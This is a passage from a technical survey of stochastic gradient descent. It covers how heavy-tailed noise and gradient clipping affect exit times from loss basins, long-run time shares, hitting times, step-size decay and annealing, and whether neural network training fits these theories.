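and the exit time is of order η^(−(J(α−1)+1)). For J = 1 this is η^(−α), the exit time without clipping. Each further jump multiplies the exit time by about η^(−(α−1)). Exits with more than J large jumps also happen, but each extra jump costs another factor of λ(η), so they are negligible for small η.

| Tail index α | Exponent of 1/η, J = 1 | J = 2 | J = 3 |
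|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Lowering the clipping threshold b slightly usually changes only the constant in front, but when r/b passes an integer, the exponent increases by α − 1. Wang and Rhee (2023) proved this in *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*. Under what they call the catastrophe principle, the rare event happens through the fewest large jumps that can cause it, while the rest of the path behaves normally.

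The 2026 paper gives the sharpest version of the exit law. From any starting point inside the basin, C η λ(η)^J times the exit time converges to an exponential variable with mean 1, where the constant C depends on b and the shape of the basin. In the limit, where SGD lands is independent of the exit time. The theorem allows the noise distribution to change with position, as long as the tail index stays the same. Only the noise at the minimum affects the exit rate without clipping, but when J is 2 or more, the noise at the points between jumps also affects it, by changing C and not the exponent.

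Wang and Rhee tested the exponents on a basin whose nearest edge is 0.64 from the minimum, with α = 1.2. Thresholds of 0.28 and 0.5 give J = 3 and J = 2, and no clipping corresponds to J = 1, so the predicted exponents are 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. The average exit time over 20 runs at each step size followed lines with these slopes on a logarithmic plot. With a threshold of 0.28 and a step size of 0.001, some runs had not left after 50 million steps, so that average is too low. In an earlier version of the experiment, Wang, Oh and Rhee took the slopes of the lines from the theory but fitted their heights to the data, so the experiment confirms the exponents but not the constants.

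### The two-well example with clipping

In the two-well example, the barrier is 0.4 from A and 0.9 from B. With b = 0.5, A has J = 1 and B has J = 2. For α = 1.5, the exit times are of order η^(−1.5) for A and η^(−2) for B. Ignoring the constants gives these values:

| Step size η | Leaving A | Leaving B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89 steps | 400 steps | 82% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |
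| 0.001 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 | 97% |

Without clipping, B's share was about 77% at every small η. Clipping slows the exit from B but not from A, because the 0.4 jump needed to leave A is shorter than b. Wang, Oh and Rhee make the general point that clipping makes SGD stay longer in wide basins but not in narrow ones.

The constants increase B's share of the time further. Each jump covers at most 0.5, so after a first jump from the minimum towards the barrier, SGD must make the second before the flow pulls it back to within 0.4 of the minimum. With the approximate curvature of 1.7, this leaves about 0.13 units of flow time, or three steps at η = 0.05 and 130 steps at η = 0.001. For Pareto noise with H(x) = x^(−1.5), adding up all pairs of jumps that succeed gives an exit rate from B of about 0.36η² per step, compared with 1.98η^1.5 from A. B's share is then about 96% at η = 0.05 and 99.4%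 at η = 0.001. The 96% is probably too high, because at η = 0.05 ordinary noise already moves SGD by at least 0.05 per step, so runs of moderate jumps also take it out of B.

The effect depends on b. With b above 0.9, a single jump can leave either well, and B's share returns to 77%. With b = 0.25, J is 2 for A and 4 for B, so the ratio of the exit times grows as 1/η instead of 1/√η. But at η = 0.001 the exit times are on the order of a million steps for A and a billion for B. Because J is rounded up to a whole number, wells with edges at 0.55 and 0.95 both have J = 2 when b = 0.5, so their shares stay fixed as η shrinks, although one well is much wider.

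### Clipping the gradient at a fixed level

In the theorems, the step limit b stays fixed while η shrinks, so the corresponding limit on the gradient, b/η, grows. *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) points out that many programs instead clip the gradient at a constant level c. The longest step is then ηc, which shrinks with η.

With c = 10 in the two-well example, the longest step is 0.5 at η = 0.05, as above. At η = 0.001 it is 0.01, and SGD needs at least 40 steps towards the barrier to leave A and 90 to leave B. Because the clipped noise is bounded, for small η the exit times grow exponentially in 1/η and again depend on the slopes and heights of the walls. When c is constant during training, the jump number is therefore useful only at step sizes where a few clipped steps can cross a basin.

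### Only the widest basins keep a share

Let J* be the largest jump number of any basin. By Theorem 3.2 of Wang and Rhee (2025), as η → 0, the position of SGD after t/(ηλ(η)^(J*)) steps converges, in the same sense as without clipping, to a continuous-time Markov chain whose only states are the minima with J = J*. It follows that, for any fixed T and ε, the fraction of the first T/(ηλ(η)^(J*)) steps that SGD spends within ε of a minimum with J = J* converges to 1 in probability as η → 0 (Corollary 3.4).

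This result follows from the exit times. A visit to a basin with jump number J < J* lasts about λ(η)^(J*−J) times as long as a visit to one of the widest basins, and this factor goes to zero as η → 0. As without clipping, the loss at the minimum has no effect, and the curvature affects only the constants.

The theorem makes the same assumptions about the loss and the noise as the one without clipping, except that gradients and noise strengths need not be bounded, because clipping limits how far a single step can move the iterate. It also excludes exceptional thresholds, such as, in one dimension, those for which r/b is a whole number. Wang, Oh and Rhee first proved the result in one dimension.

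How quickly the narrow basins lose their share of the time depends on α and on the strength of the noise. With α = 1.2 and H(x) = x^(−1.2), λ is 0.25 at η = 0.001, so needing one more jump to leave a basin lengthens the stay only about fourfold. Multiplying the noise by 0.1 divides λ by about 16, which makes the preference for wide basins much stronger but slows every exit.

### Passing through narrow basins

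SGD can still pass through a narrow basin on its way between wide ones. The limiting chain leaves such visits out because they take a vanishing share of the time, but they affect where SGD goes next. Wang and Rhee account for them with absorption probabilities. From each narrow basin, SGD moves to other basins with probabilities proportional to its exit rates, until it reaches one of the widest. The rate at which the limiting chain moves from wide minimum i to wide minimum j is

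Q(i, j) = Σₖ q(i, k) θ(j | k), where k runs over all minima except i.

Here q(i, k) is the rate at which SGD leaves i and lands in basin k, and θ(j | k) is the probability that SGD, starting from k, reaches j before any other of the widest minima. If k is one of the widest, θ(k | k) = 1.

In the four-well test function from the simulation without clipping, for example, the minima have jump numbers 1, 2, 1 and 2 from left to right when b = 0.5. Two jumps from the second minimum lead to the first or the third basin, two from the fourth lead only to the third, and one from the first leads to the second. The edges of the third basin lie 0.29 to the left and 0.21 to the right of its minimum, so for α = 1.2 SGD leaves it to the left at a rate proportional to 0.29^(−1.2) ≈ 4.4 and to the right at a rate proportional to 0.21^(−1.2) ≈ 6.5. It therefore moves to the fourth basin with probability 60%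 and to the second with probability 40%.

If SGD starts in a narrow basin, the limiting chain starts at a wide minimum chosen at random with the same absorption probabilities. For example, if SGD starts in the third basin of the test function, the chain starts in the fourth with probability 60%.

### When the starting point matters

The theorem also requires that SGD can get from each minimum to every other by typical exits, meaning exits that use no more jumps than necessary. Wang and Rhee express this condition with the typical transition graph, which has an arrow from i to j if J(i) jumps from minimum i can reach basin j. The graph must be irreducible, meaning that a path of arrows leads from each minimum to every other.

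In their example with three wells, the edges of the middle well lie 0.6 to the left and 0.9 to the right of its minimum. With a clipping threshold of b = 0.5, SGD can reach either neighbour in two jumps. With b = 0.4, two jumps cover at most 0.8, so typical exits lead only to the left, and going right takes three jumps. If the left well's edge is 0.3 from its minimum and the right well's is 0.7, then with b = 0.4 SGD needs at least 1, 2 and 2 jumps to leave the left, middle and right wells, respectively.

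Over about 1/(ηλ²) steps, a run that starts in the left or middle well never visits the right well, and a run that starts in the right well leaves and does not return. Over much longer runs, SGD leaves the right well at a rate of order ηλ² and enters it from the middle well at a rate of order ηλ³. Balancing the two flows gives the right well a share of order λ, which goes to zero as λ does, even though its edge is farther from its minimum than the middle well's is. For b = 0.5, both wells keep a fixed share. Outside the irreducible case, a large jump number therefore does not guarantee that a basin keeps its share.

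The starting point matters most if the graph contains several groups of minima that typical exits never leave. Suppose a fourth well makes the example symmetric. Each of the two middle wells then has its outer edge 0.6 from its minimum and its inner edge 0.9 away. With b = 0.4, a run stays in the pair of wells where it started until three jumps come close together. For α = 1.5, H(x) = x^(−1.5) and η = 0.001, SGD leaves a middle well after about a million steps but needs about 32 million to cross between the pairs, ignoring constants. Wang and Rhee prove that, within one such group, SGD behaves as in Theorem 3.2, with the largest jump number in the group in place of J*. In a group that SGD can leave by typical exits, it follows a similar chain until it leaves.

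### Simulations

Wang and Rhee also simulated SGD on the four-well function with clipping at b = 0.5, again with α = 1.2 and η = 0.001, in ten runs of ten million steps that all started in the narrow third well. The clipped runs spent almost all their time near the second and fourth minima, whose basins are the wide ones. (One sentence in the paper's introduction calls them the first and third.)

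The noise was 0.1 times a heavy-tailed variable, so the chance that it exceeds 1/η = 1,000 is about 10,000^(−1.2), or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and leaving a narrow well takes about 6 × 10⁴ steps. Since λ ≈ 0.016, leaving a wide well takes about 4 × 10⁶ steps. Narrow and wide wells alternate along the line, so SGD visits them alternately and spends about 1.6% of its time in the narrow ones. Without clipping, it spends about 18% of its time in the narrow wells in the long run.

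These estimates ignore the distances to the edges. Including them shortens the estimated stays to about 12,000 steps in the third well and roughly a million in the second, so a run contains perhaps ten exits from wide wells. Most exits from the second well lead to the first, from which SGD comes straight back. The histograms are good evidence that SGD avoids narrow wells, but ten million steps are too few to measure how it divides its time between the two wide ones.

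In two dimensions, Wang, Oh and Rhee modified the Himmelblau function so that, for b = 2.15, SGD needs one jump to leave two of its four basins and two jumps to leave the other two. They also replaced the minimum of one wide basin with a line segment of minima, a case their theorem does not cover. They ran SGD for 30 million steps with η = 0.0005 and α = 1.2, starting near the minimum of a narrow basin. SGD spent much less time in the narrow basins with clipping than without. With clipping, it also wandered along the whole line segment of minima instead of settling at one point.

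### Injecting heavy-tailed noise into neural networks

To make the gradient noise heavy-tailed, Wang, Oh and Rhee compute a gradient on a small batch, subtract the gradient on a large batch to get a sample of the ordinary noise, and multiply this sample by a heavy-tailed random number Z:

g = g_small* + Z (g_small − g_large).

Here g_small and g_small* are gradients on small batches. The first variant draws a separate batch for each, and the second uses the same batch for both. Because g_small − g_large averages to zero, the extra term does not change the average direction of the step. Z is 0.5 times a Pareto variable with α = 1.4. In 25,000 steps the largest value of Z is typically around 700, and the method clips the step at length b.

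The 2025 paper compares these variants with ordinary SGD on three tasks, with five runs of each method per task. The first task trains the small network LeNet on 1,200 FashionMNIST clothing images, 200 of them with random labels. The other two train the larger network VGG11, one on 25,000 house-number images from SVHN and the other on the full CIFAR10 training set of photographs. The step size was 0.05 for every method except the one with unclipped noise. The table gives the mean test accuracy in percent, with the expected sharpness in brackets. Expected sharpness is the average change in the training loss when Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 is added to every weight.

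| Method | FashionMNIST, LeNet | SVHN, VGG11 | CIFAR10, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-batch SGD | 68.8 (0.028) | 82.9 (0.61) | 69.8 (1.95) |
| Small-batch SGD | 68.9 (0.0082) | 85.9 (0.041) | 74.5 (0.039) |
| Small-batch SGD with clipping | 68.4 (0.0090) | 86.0 (0.037) | 74.2 (0.055) |
| Injected noise, no clipping | 52.5 (0.084) | 30.5 (2.45) | 40.1 (3.71) |
| Injected noise with clipping, variant 1 | 69.6 (0.0028) | 88.3 (0.0023) | 76.2 (0.023) |
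| Injected noise with clipping, variant 2 | 70.0 (0.0016) | 88.2 (0.0030) | 75.5 (0.060) |

The clearest gain is on SVHN, where both variants beat small-batch SGD by more than two percentage points in accuracy and reached solutions more than ten times flatter. Accuracy was also higher on the other two tasks, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. On CIFAR10, variant 2 had a higher sharpness than plain small-batch SGD, 0.060 against 0.039. The 2022 paper had found the opposite order in the same comparison, 0.037 against 0.050, so five runs are too few to rank the two methods by sharpness on that task. A step with injected noise also uses gradients on 1,100 to 1,400 examples instead of 100, and the methods had equal numbers of steps, not equal computing time.

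The other rows test each ingredient separately. Clipping alone made little difference, because ordinary noise rarely produces steps long enough to clip. Injected noise without clipping made the weights diverge. Even after Wang and Rhee cut the step size tenfold, capped the weights and trained several times longer, the confidence intervals for accuracy extended about 30 points on either side. Good results therefore required both ingredients. But clipping may help only by preventing divergence, so the comparison is not evidence that it works by removing narrow basins from the path of SGD.

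The experiments also differ from the theorem's setting in several ways. Wang and Rhee measured accuracy and sharpness at the end of training, not crossings between basins, and the jump numbers of a network's basins are unknown. The theorem predicts a preference for wide basins, whereas the sharpness measure describes the loss close to the final weights. The injected noise is a multiple of the minibatch noise, which cannot point in every direction when the network has more parameters than training examples. For the last 5,000 steps, which were half of the training on FashionMNIST and a sixth on the other tasks, Wang and Rhee used large-batch SGD without injected noise so that the network could settle at a minimum. The theorem describes only the steps before that, but the measured solution depends on both phases.

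Another experiment added the method to Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size of each parameter. Wang and Rhee first tuned Adam on wide residual networks, a type of image classifier, and then inserted a clipped heavy-tailed step after each Adam step during the first 60% of training. Over five runs each, test accuracy rose in all six settings:

| Network (depth–width factor) | CIFAR10, Adam | CIFAR10, with heavy-tailed steps | CIFAR100, Adam | CIFAR100, with heavy-tailed steps |
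|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–8 | 93.4% | 94.5% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| 28–10 | 93.6% | 94.8% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| 40–4 | 93.5% | 95.1% | 74.5% | 77.3% |

These gains are larger than the variation between runs, and the solutions were also flatter in almost every setting. However, to save computation, Wang and Rhee left out the large-batch gradient, so Z multiplies a whole minibatch gradient instead of its noise. Z is always positive and averages 1.75, so before clipping the extra step is on average an SGD step 2.75 times as long as its nominal step size of 0.1 implies. Part of the improvement may therefore come from mixing SGD into Adam. Wang and Rhee compared the method only with plain Adam. Comparing it with Adam plus ordinary SGD steps of the same average length would separate this effect from that of the heavy tails.

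## How long it takes to reach the long-run shares

The long-run shares describe an endless run. How much of this behaviour can appear in a finite run depends on the exit time from each basin, the hitting time and the mixing time. The hitting time is the number of steps until SGD first comes close to the global minimum, and it may include several exits. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution of the iterate is close to the invariant measure, whatever the starting point.

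In the two-well example with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and η = 0.05, leaving A takes about e⁴⁰ steps and leaving B about e²⁸, ignoring prefactors. The global minimum is in A, so the hitting time from B is also about e²⁸, and the mixing time is of the same order. If SGD leaves A with probability q_A per step and B with probability q_B, each step multiplies the gap between the current probability of being in B and its long-run value by 1 − q_A − q_B, so the mixing time depends mainly on q_B, the larger of the two. Estimating B's share from a single run takes far longer, because a run in A takes about e⁴⁰ steps to reach B even once.

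SGD mixes quickly when the loss has only one minimum. Near a minimum of curvature k, each step multiplies the expected displacement by 1 − ηk, and the starting point stops mattering once the remaining displacement is small compared with the cloud of width √η. This takes about log(1/η)/(2ηk) steps, or 18 for B's curvature at η = 0.05. *The mixing time of Mean-Field Gibbs-Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) proves a mixing time of order (1/η) log(1/η) for SGD with one minimum, confined to a bounded region, and notes that an additional local minimum makes it exponential. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020) describes the same contrast for the diffusion approximation. Per unit of flow time, the diffusion approaches its stationary density at a rate that is independent of η if the loss is strongly convex, but exponentially small in 1/η if it is non-convex.

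### The expected time to reach the global minimum

In their paper on convergence times, Azizian and colleagues define the hitting time τ as the first step at which SGD lies within δ of the set Q of global minima. For any tolerance ε > 0 and small enough δ and η, they prove that the mean of τ from a starting point x satisfies

exp((E(Q|x) − ε)/η) ≤ E_x[τ] ≤ exp((E(Q|x) + ε)/η).

The lower bound also requires the loss to pull strongly enough towards Q from nearby.

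The energy E(Q|x) is a difference between two graph costs. A finite Markov chain shows where the subtraction comes from. Suppose the chain starts in state 1, can also visit state 2, and stops at Q. Solving the two linear equations for the mean times gives, for a start in state 1,

T₁ = (p₁₂ + p₂₁ + p₂Q) / (p₁Q p₂Q + p₁Q p₂₁ + p₁₂ p₂Q).

Each term in the denominator is a transition forest, which has one arrow out of every state except Q, arranged so that all paths end in Q. Each term in the numerator is a pruning, which has one arrow fewer and no path from state 1 to Q. As with the spanning trees that give the long-run shares, the cheapest graph dominates each sum when η is small. The mean time from component p is therefore about exp(E(Q|p)/η), where

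E(Q|p) = cost of the cheapest forest − cost of the cheapest pruning.

The transition costs here are computed only over paths that avoid Q. For a general starting point x, Azizian and colleagues take E(Q|p) minus the transition cost from x to p for each component p, then use the largest result, or zero if every result is negative.

### The three-hump camel function

Azizian and colleagues illustrate the formula with a modified version of the three-hump camel function, a standard test function in two variables with three minima in a row. Their formula for the function gives these losses:

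| Critical point | Loss |
|---|---|
| Left minimum (global) | −7.2 |
| Saddle between left and middle | 1.6 |
| Middle minimum | 0 |
| Saddle between middle and right | 0.8 |
| Right minimum | −3.3 |

SGD starts at the middle minimum. Under Gaussian noise a transition costs 2/σ² times the climb, and descents are free. The cheapest forest contains the climb of 1.6 from the middle to the left saddle and the climb of 4.1 from the right minimum to the right saddle, 5.7 in total. The cheapest pruning leaves the right minimum without an outgoing arrow and sends the middle one there, a climb of 0.8. The difference is 4.9, so

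E[τ] ≈ exp(2 × 4.9/(ησ²)).

The direct route to the global minimum, on the left, requires a climb of 1.6. The climb to the right is half as high, so for small η SGD almost always falls into the right well first. It then needs about exp(2 × 4.1/(ησ²)) steps to climb back, and it repeats this excursion about exp(2 × 0.8/(ησ²)) times before it goes left. The time to reach the global minimum therefore depends mainly on the depth of the right well.

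The exponent of the mean time does not depend on the height of the saddle in front of the trap. If that saddle had a loss of 3, only about one run in exp(2 × 1.4/(ησ²)) would fall into the right well before reaching the global minimum, but it would stay there for about exp(2 × 6.3/(ησ²)) steps. The exponent of the mean time would still be 4.9. Most runs, however, would finish after about exp(2 × 1.6/(ησ²)) steps, so the mean can be far from the time a typical run takes.

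The earlier simulation, in which the theoretical slope explained 97% of the variation, used this function with σ = 50 and stopped each run once it came within 0.01 of the global minimum. The run times formed two clusters, which roughly correspond to the direct route and the route through the right well.

The fit is good evidence for the slope, but only at moderate exponents. With σ = 50 the exponent is about 0.0039/η, or 3.9 at η = 0.001, and much larger exponents would have made the runs too long to finish. At any step size that allows the runs to finish, a typical noise step is longer than the target radius of 0.01, so part of the measured time is spent searching for a small target inside the right basin. That search time changes only as a power of η, so it does not affect the exponent, but it can change the slope of a line fitted over a short range.

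### Why the exponent vanishes without spurious minima

A spurious minimum is a local minimum that is not global. If a loss has none, every critical component outside Q is a saddle or a maximum, and SGD can leave it by following the gradient flow downhill. A forest made only of such descents adds nothing to the energy E(Q|x), so the energy is zero from every start and the hitting time grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η. Conversely, SGD must climb against the gradient to leave a spurious minimum, so a run that starts there has positive energy.

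Azizian and colleagues apply this to neural networks using earlier results on their losses. Under some conditions, a network with a hidden layer at least as wide as the number N of training examples has no spurious minima. Narrower networks generally have some, but hidden layers about √N wide can make these minima arbitrarily shallow. Azizian and colleagues also show that the energy is at most 2/σ² times the greatest climb SGD must make on the way to Q, plus an error that is small when the noise is nearly Gaussian. A bound on the depth of the spurious minima therefore gives a bound on the hitting time.

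### Which limit comes first

The theorems on the long-run shares first take the number of steps n to infinity for each fixed η, which leads to an invariant measure, and only then take η to zero.

In the opposite order of limits, where η goes to zero while the flow time nη stays fixed, SGD follows the gradient flow towards the minimum of the basin where it started. The time it spends in each basin then depends only on the starting point.

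Intermediate cases arise when n grows as e^(s/η) for a fixed s. A crossing of cost B has then almost certainly happened if s > B and almost certainly not if s < B. Take the example with three wells a, b and c, where leaving a or b costs 0.2, leaving c costs 3, and c has the smallest long-run share:

| Number of steps e^(s/η) | Start in a | Start in c |
|---|---|---|
| s < 0.2 | in a | in c |
| 0.2 < s < 3 | in a or b, about equally likely | in c |
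| s > 3 | in a or b, about equally likely | in a or b, about equally likely |

At η = 0.05, the times in the middle row range from about 55 to 10²⁶ steps. Any run of practical length that starts in c therefore stays there, although c's long-run share is only e^(−20) times a's.

### What happens between settling and leaving

*Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues, 2025) studies shorter, more practical runs for losses in one variable. Suppose the noise has finite variance and SGD starts a fixed distance inside a basin. If nη goes to infinity and nη² goes to zero, the position after n steps converges in probability to the minimum of that basin. At η = 0.001, these conditions correspond to well over 1,000 steps and well under a million.

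The lower limit is the settling time. The upper limit has to hold for all noise with finite variance, including power-law noise with a tail index just above 2, which drives SGD out of a basin after little more than 1/η² steps. Under light-tailed noise, SGD takes exponentially long to leave. For a tail index α between 1 and 2, the upper limit is the exit time itself, 1/H(1/η), or about η^(−α) steps.

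A run that starts near a maximum or an inflection point can get stuck there instead. Near a smooth maximum such as −x²/2, the noise first moves SGD a distance of order √η, and the slope then multiplies the displacement by 1 + η at every step. SGD therefore takes about (1/(2η)) log(1/η) steps to move a fixed distance away, or about 3,500 steps at η = 0.001. Dudukalov and colleagues show that this threshold is sharp, with SGD still at the maximum after 0.9 times as many steps and gone after 1.1 times as many.

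Flatter critical points hold SGD for longer. If the first K derivatives of the loss vanish, the slope at distance δ is of order δ^K. Over n steps the noise moves SGD by about η√n and the slope by about ηnδ^K, and both equal δ when

δ = η^(1/(K+1)) and n = η^(−2K/(K+1)).

SGD takes about 32,000 steps to leave a maximum with K = 3, such as a quartic one, at η = 0.001, and this number approaches 1/η² as K grows. A run of moderate length can therefore spend all its steps near a maximum, even though SGD spends exponentially less time there than near some minimum according to the long-run theory.

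SGD does not get stuck at a sharp maximum shaped like an inverted V, but the basin it falls into is random. Dudukalov and colleagues simulated a peak with slope 5 on the left and 1 on the right. They started each run at the top, where the recursion uses the right-hand slope. With symmetric, exponentially distributed noise, the theoretical chance of going left is 28.5%, and 28.2% of 100,000 runs at η = 0.01 went left. Near the peak, the slope and the noise both contribute steps proportional to η, so these odds do not change as η shrinks.

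### Are exponential times too long to matter?

Wang and Rhee object that the light-tailed theory predicts "unreasonably slow exploration". Under that theory, SGD with small steps would need an extremely long time to leave any minimum, yet it finds flatter minima within ordinary training runs. They prefer to model gradient noise as heavy-tailed, which makes exit times grow only polynomially in 1/η, although the evidence that gradient noise has power-law tails is weak.

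The objection is strong when h, η and σ² are all as unfavourable as in the two-well example, where the exponent 2h/(ησ²) is 28 and leaving B takes e²⁸ steps. But the exponent is sensitive to each of them. If the climb out of B were 0.2 instead of 0.7, leaving would take e⁸ steps, or about 3,000. Azizian and colleagues have shallow spurious minima like this in mind for wide networks.

Larger steps also shorten the time needed. At η = 0.2 the factor for B is e⁷, or about 1,100 steps. However, A has curvature 12.5, so gradient steps there are unstable once η exceeds 0.16. At η = 0.2 SGD therefore could not settle in A, and the small-η theory does not apply.

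Noise that varies with position can speed up escape from some minima and not others. When the variance is proportional to loss times curvature, SGD leaves A in about 2,000 steps but still needs about 10¹⁰ to leave B. Within a realistic run, it escapes sharp wells with a high loss and stays in flat ones, the pattern Wang and Rhee want to explain. SGD can also reach flatter minima without crossing a barrier, by drifting along a connected set of minima. Finding flat minima in training therefore does not refute the light-tailed theory, and does not show that SGD has had time to reach its long-run shares.

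### Fast escape against tight concentration

Keeping the step size η large makes it easier to leave a minimum, but it also widens the cloud of iterates around the global minimum. Shen, Herman and colleagues (2026) work out this trade-off for constant Gaussian noise in *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons*, then turn to a different algorithm that updates whole paths instead of points.

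Write Λ = 2/(ησ²). The stationary density of the diffusion is proportional to exp(−Λf), and leaving a spurious minimum of depth h takes a time of about exp(Λh). Near a global minimum with Hessian H, the density is approximately Gaussian with covariance (ΛH)⁻¹, so the mean squared distance from the minimum is tr(H⁻¹)/Λ. To keep the iterates within about ε of the minimum, Λ must be at least about tr(H⁻¹)/ε². The shortest escape time compatible with that precision is therefore about

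exp(h tr(H⁻¹)/ε²).

If the loss is a sum of d identical functions of one coordinate, each with curvature k at its global minimum, the exponent is dh/(kε²). For 100 copies of the two-well example, with h = 0.7, k = 12.5 and ε = 0.5, Λ must be at least 32, and the escape time is about e²², or several billion. The exponent grows with d because the allowed total distance ε is held fixed. If the allowed error were fixed per coordinate, ε² would grow in proportion to d and the exponent would not depend on d.

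The same conflict arises when the goal is a low loss. At a quadratic minimum, each direction adds ησ²/4 to the average loss, so keeping the excess loss below ε in d dimensions requires η to be at most 4ε/(dσ²). Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* that with a constant step size of order ε/d, SGD needs a number of steps exponential in d on some losses that are sums of one-variable functions.

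### Steps that shrink to zero

Decreasing the step size during the run eases the conflict, because large early steps let SGD cross barriers and small later steps concentrate its time near the favored minima. Which minima it reaches depends on how fast the step size shrinks.

The classical theory of Robbins and Monro uses steps ηₙ whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum, such as ηₙ = 1/n. The infinite sum lets SGD travel any distance, and the finite sum of squares limits the total variance of the noise. Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* that SGD converges with probability 1 under a very broad range of step-size schedules and avoids strict saddle points (those with a direction of negative curvature).

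The minimum a run converges to depends on its early path. According to *On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation* (2010), a run that is well inside a basin at step n₀ converges there with probability 1 − O(b(n₀)), where b(n₀) is the sum of all later squared steps. For ηₙ = 1/n this sum is about 1/n₀. The chance of leaving is much smaller when the noise has lighter tails. In the two-well example with Gaussian noise, the chance of leaving B at step n is roughly e^(−1.4n), and these chances sum to about 10⁻¹² from step 20 onwards. Each run therefore ends at one minimum, and the proportion of runs that end at each minimum depends on where the first, large steps took them. These proportions need not resemble the long-run shares at any constant η.

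Reaching the global minimum with certainty takes much slower cooling. Simulated annealing is an optimization method that accepts random uphill moves with a probability governed by a temperature T, which falls over time. Hajek settled how fast it may fall in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*. With T(t) = c/log(1 + t), the process converges in probability to the set of global minima if and only if c is at least the depth d* of the deepest local minimum that is not global. The reason is that a process in a well of depth d* escapes at time t with probability of about

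exp(−d*/T(t)) = (1 + t)^(−d*/c).

The sum of these probabilities over all t is infinite when c ≥ d*, so the process always escapes eventually. When c < d*, the sum is finite and the process may stay trapped forever. Tang and Zhou (2021), in *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization*, analyse the convergence rate of annealed diffusions and their discrete versions and find a phase transition at a critical depth of the loss.

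Robbins–Monro steps fail this test because the temperature of SGD, ησ²/2, falls in proportion to η. Gelfand and Mitter, in *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization*, study a recursion with a separate noise term,

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − aₖ(∇f(xₖ) + ξₖ) + bₖWₖ,

where ξₖ is the gradient noise and Wₖ is added Gaussian noise. In *Metropolis-type Annealing Algorithms for Global Optimization in IRd* (1990), they take aₖ = A/k and bₖ of order 1/√(k log log k). The temperature of the added noise is bₖ²/(2aₖ), which falls like 1/log log k. Since the flow time after k steps is t ≈ A log k, this is Hajek's 1/log t. The temperature of the gradient noise falls like 1/k, which is exponential in t and far too fast to keep crossing barriers.

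To follow Hajek's rule without added noise, SGD would need steps of about ηₙ = c/log n, where c is at least the transition cost out of the worst spurious minimum. The squares of these steps have an infinite sum, so the schedule violates the Robbins–Monro condition. The schedule is also no faster than a constant step. In the two-well example, c must be at least 1.4, so ηₙ takes at least e²⁸ steps to fall to 0.05, and SGD with a constant η = 0.05 needs e²⁸ steps to leave B.

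Cooling takes far fewer steps if a small chance of failure is acceptable. Suppose a run spends most of a million steps near η = 0.1, where leaving B takes about e¹⁴ steps, and η then decreases. That is about long enough to reach the shares for η = 0.1, under which B's share is e^(−6) times A's. Later crossings are too rare to change this, so about one run in 400 ends in B. The final outcome therefore reflects the shares at the step size where crossing stopped, rather than at the last step size.

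Ozgul and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea for losses that, after a rotation, are sums of functions of a few coordinates each. If the step size starts at a constant and decreases in equal amounts to order ε²/d, SGD with Gaussian noise comes within ε of the lowest loss with probability at least 2/3, in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The proof uses the fact that the distribution reached at each step size is already close to the long-run distribution for the next step size, so SGD never has to cross a barrier from the worst starting point at a small step size.

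A rough calculation shows why polynomial time is enough. One of the paper's test functions is the sum of (xᵢ² − 1)² + 0.3xᵢ over d coordinates. For each coordinate, the wrong well has a loss 0.6 higher than the right one and a depth of about 0.72. For SGD to have at most about one wrong coordinate on average, the noise must be low enough that the wrong well's share is 1/d, which means exp(−0.6Λ) = 1/d. Leaving the wrong well then takes a time of about exp(0.72Λ) = d^1.2. Smaller steps are needed only afterwards, to reduce the spread of the iterates around the minimum.

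In ten experimental runs, the decaying schedule took a median of 8 million steps, or about 42 seconds, to bring all 400 coordinates of this function near their global minima. With a constant step size, the time needed grew roughly exponentially with d across the dimensions tested. The decaying schedule also worked on a version with coupled coordinates, which the theorem does not cover.

Ozgul and colleagues tuned a schedule for each function, and their proof assumes that one SGD step brings distributions together about as fast as the corresponding diffusion. The exponential advantage is over a constant step small enough to reach the final accuracy. A constant step of order 1/log d would also find the right wells in polynomial time, but its iterates would stay too spread out to reach that accuracy.

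## Does neural network training behave this way?

A common explanation of why neural networks do well on new data combines the theory of long-run shares with a claim about flat minima. It has five steps:

1. The training loss of a network has separate basins.
2. SGD moves between them during training.
3. Training lasts long enough for the long-run shares to matter.
4. The basins with the largest shares are flat.
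5. Flat minima generalize better, meaning that the models there do better on new data.

The third step is the weakest. In experiments on neural networks, SGD enters one region of the loss early in training and stays there, so a run ends long before the share of time spent in each basin could stabilize.

### Separate basins or one connected valley

The direct evidence for separate basins comes from repeated training. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a fully connected network on MNIST digits many times from the same starting weights, changing only the minibatches. The runs ended at several distinct points, all with zero training error, and the loss rose to a barrier along the interpolation between these points.

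Two minima may be connected by a low-loss path even if another path between them crosses a barrier. In 2018 Garipov and colleagues, and separately Draxler and colleagues, found curved paths of low, nearly constant loss between networks trained from different random starts. Researchers call this property mode connectivity. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes Nguyen's proof of a similar result. For networks with piecewise-linear activations and enough parameters, the set of points with loss below any given value is connected and unbounded. A well surrounded by barriers would be a separate piece of such a set, so these losses have no separate wells.

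Nguyen's result also conflicts with the assumption, in the theorems on long-run shares, that the loss grows without limit in every direction. Weight decay restores that growth but can also create separate wells, as in the linear networks discussed below.

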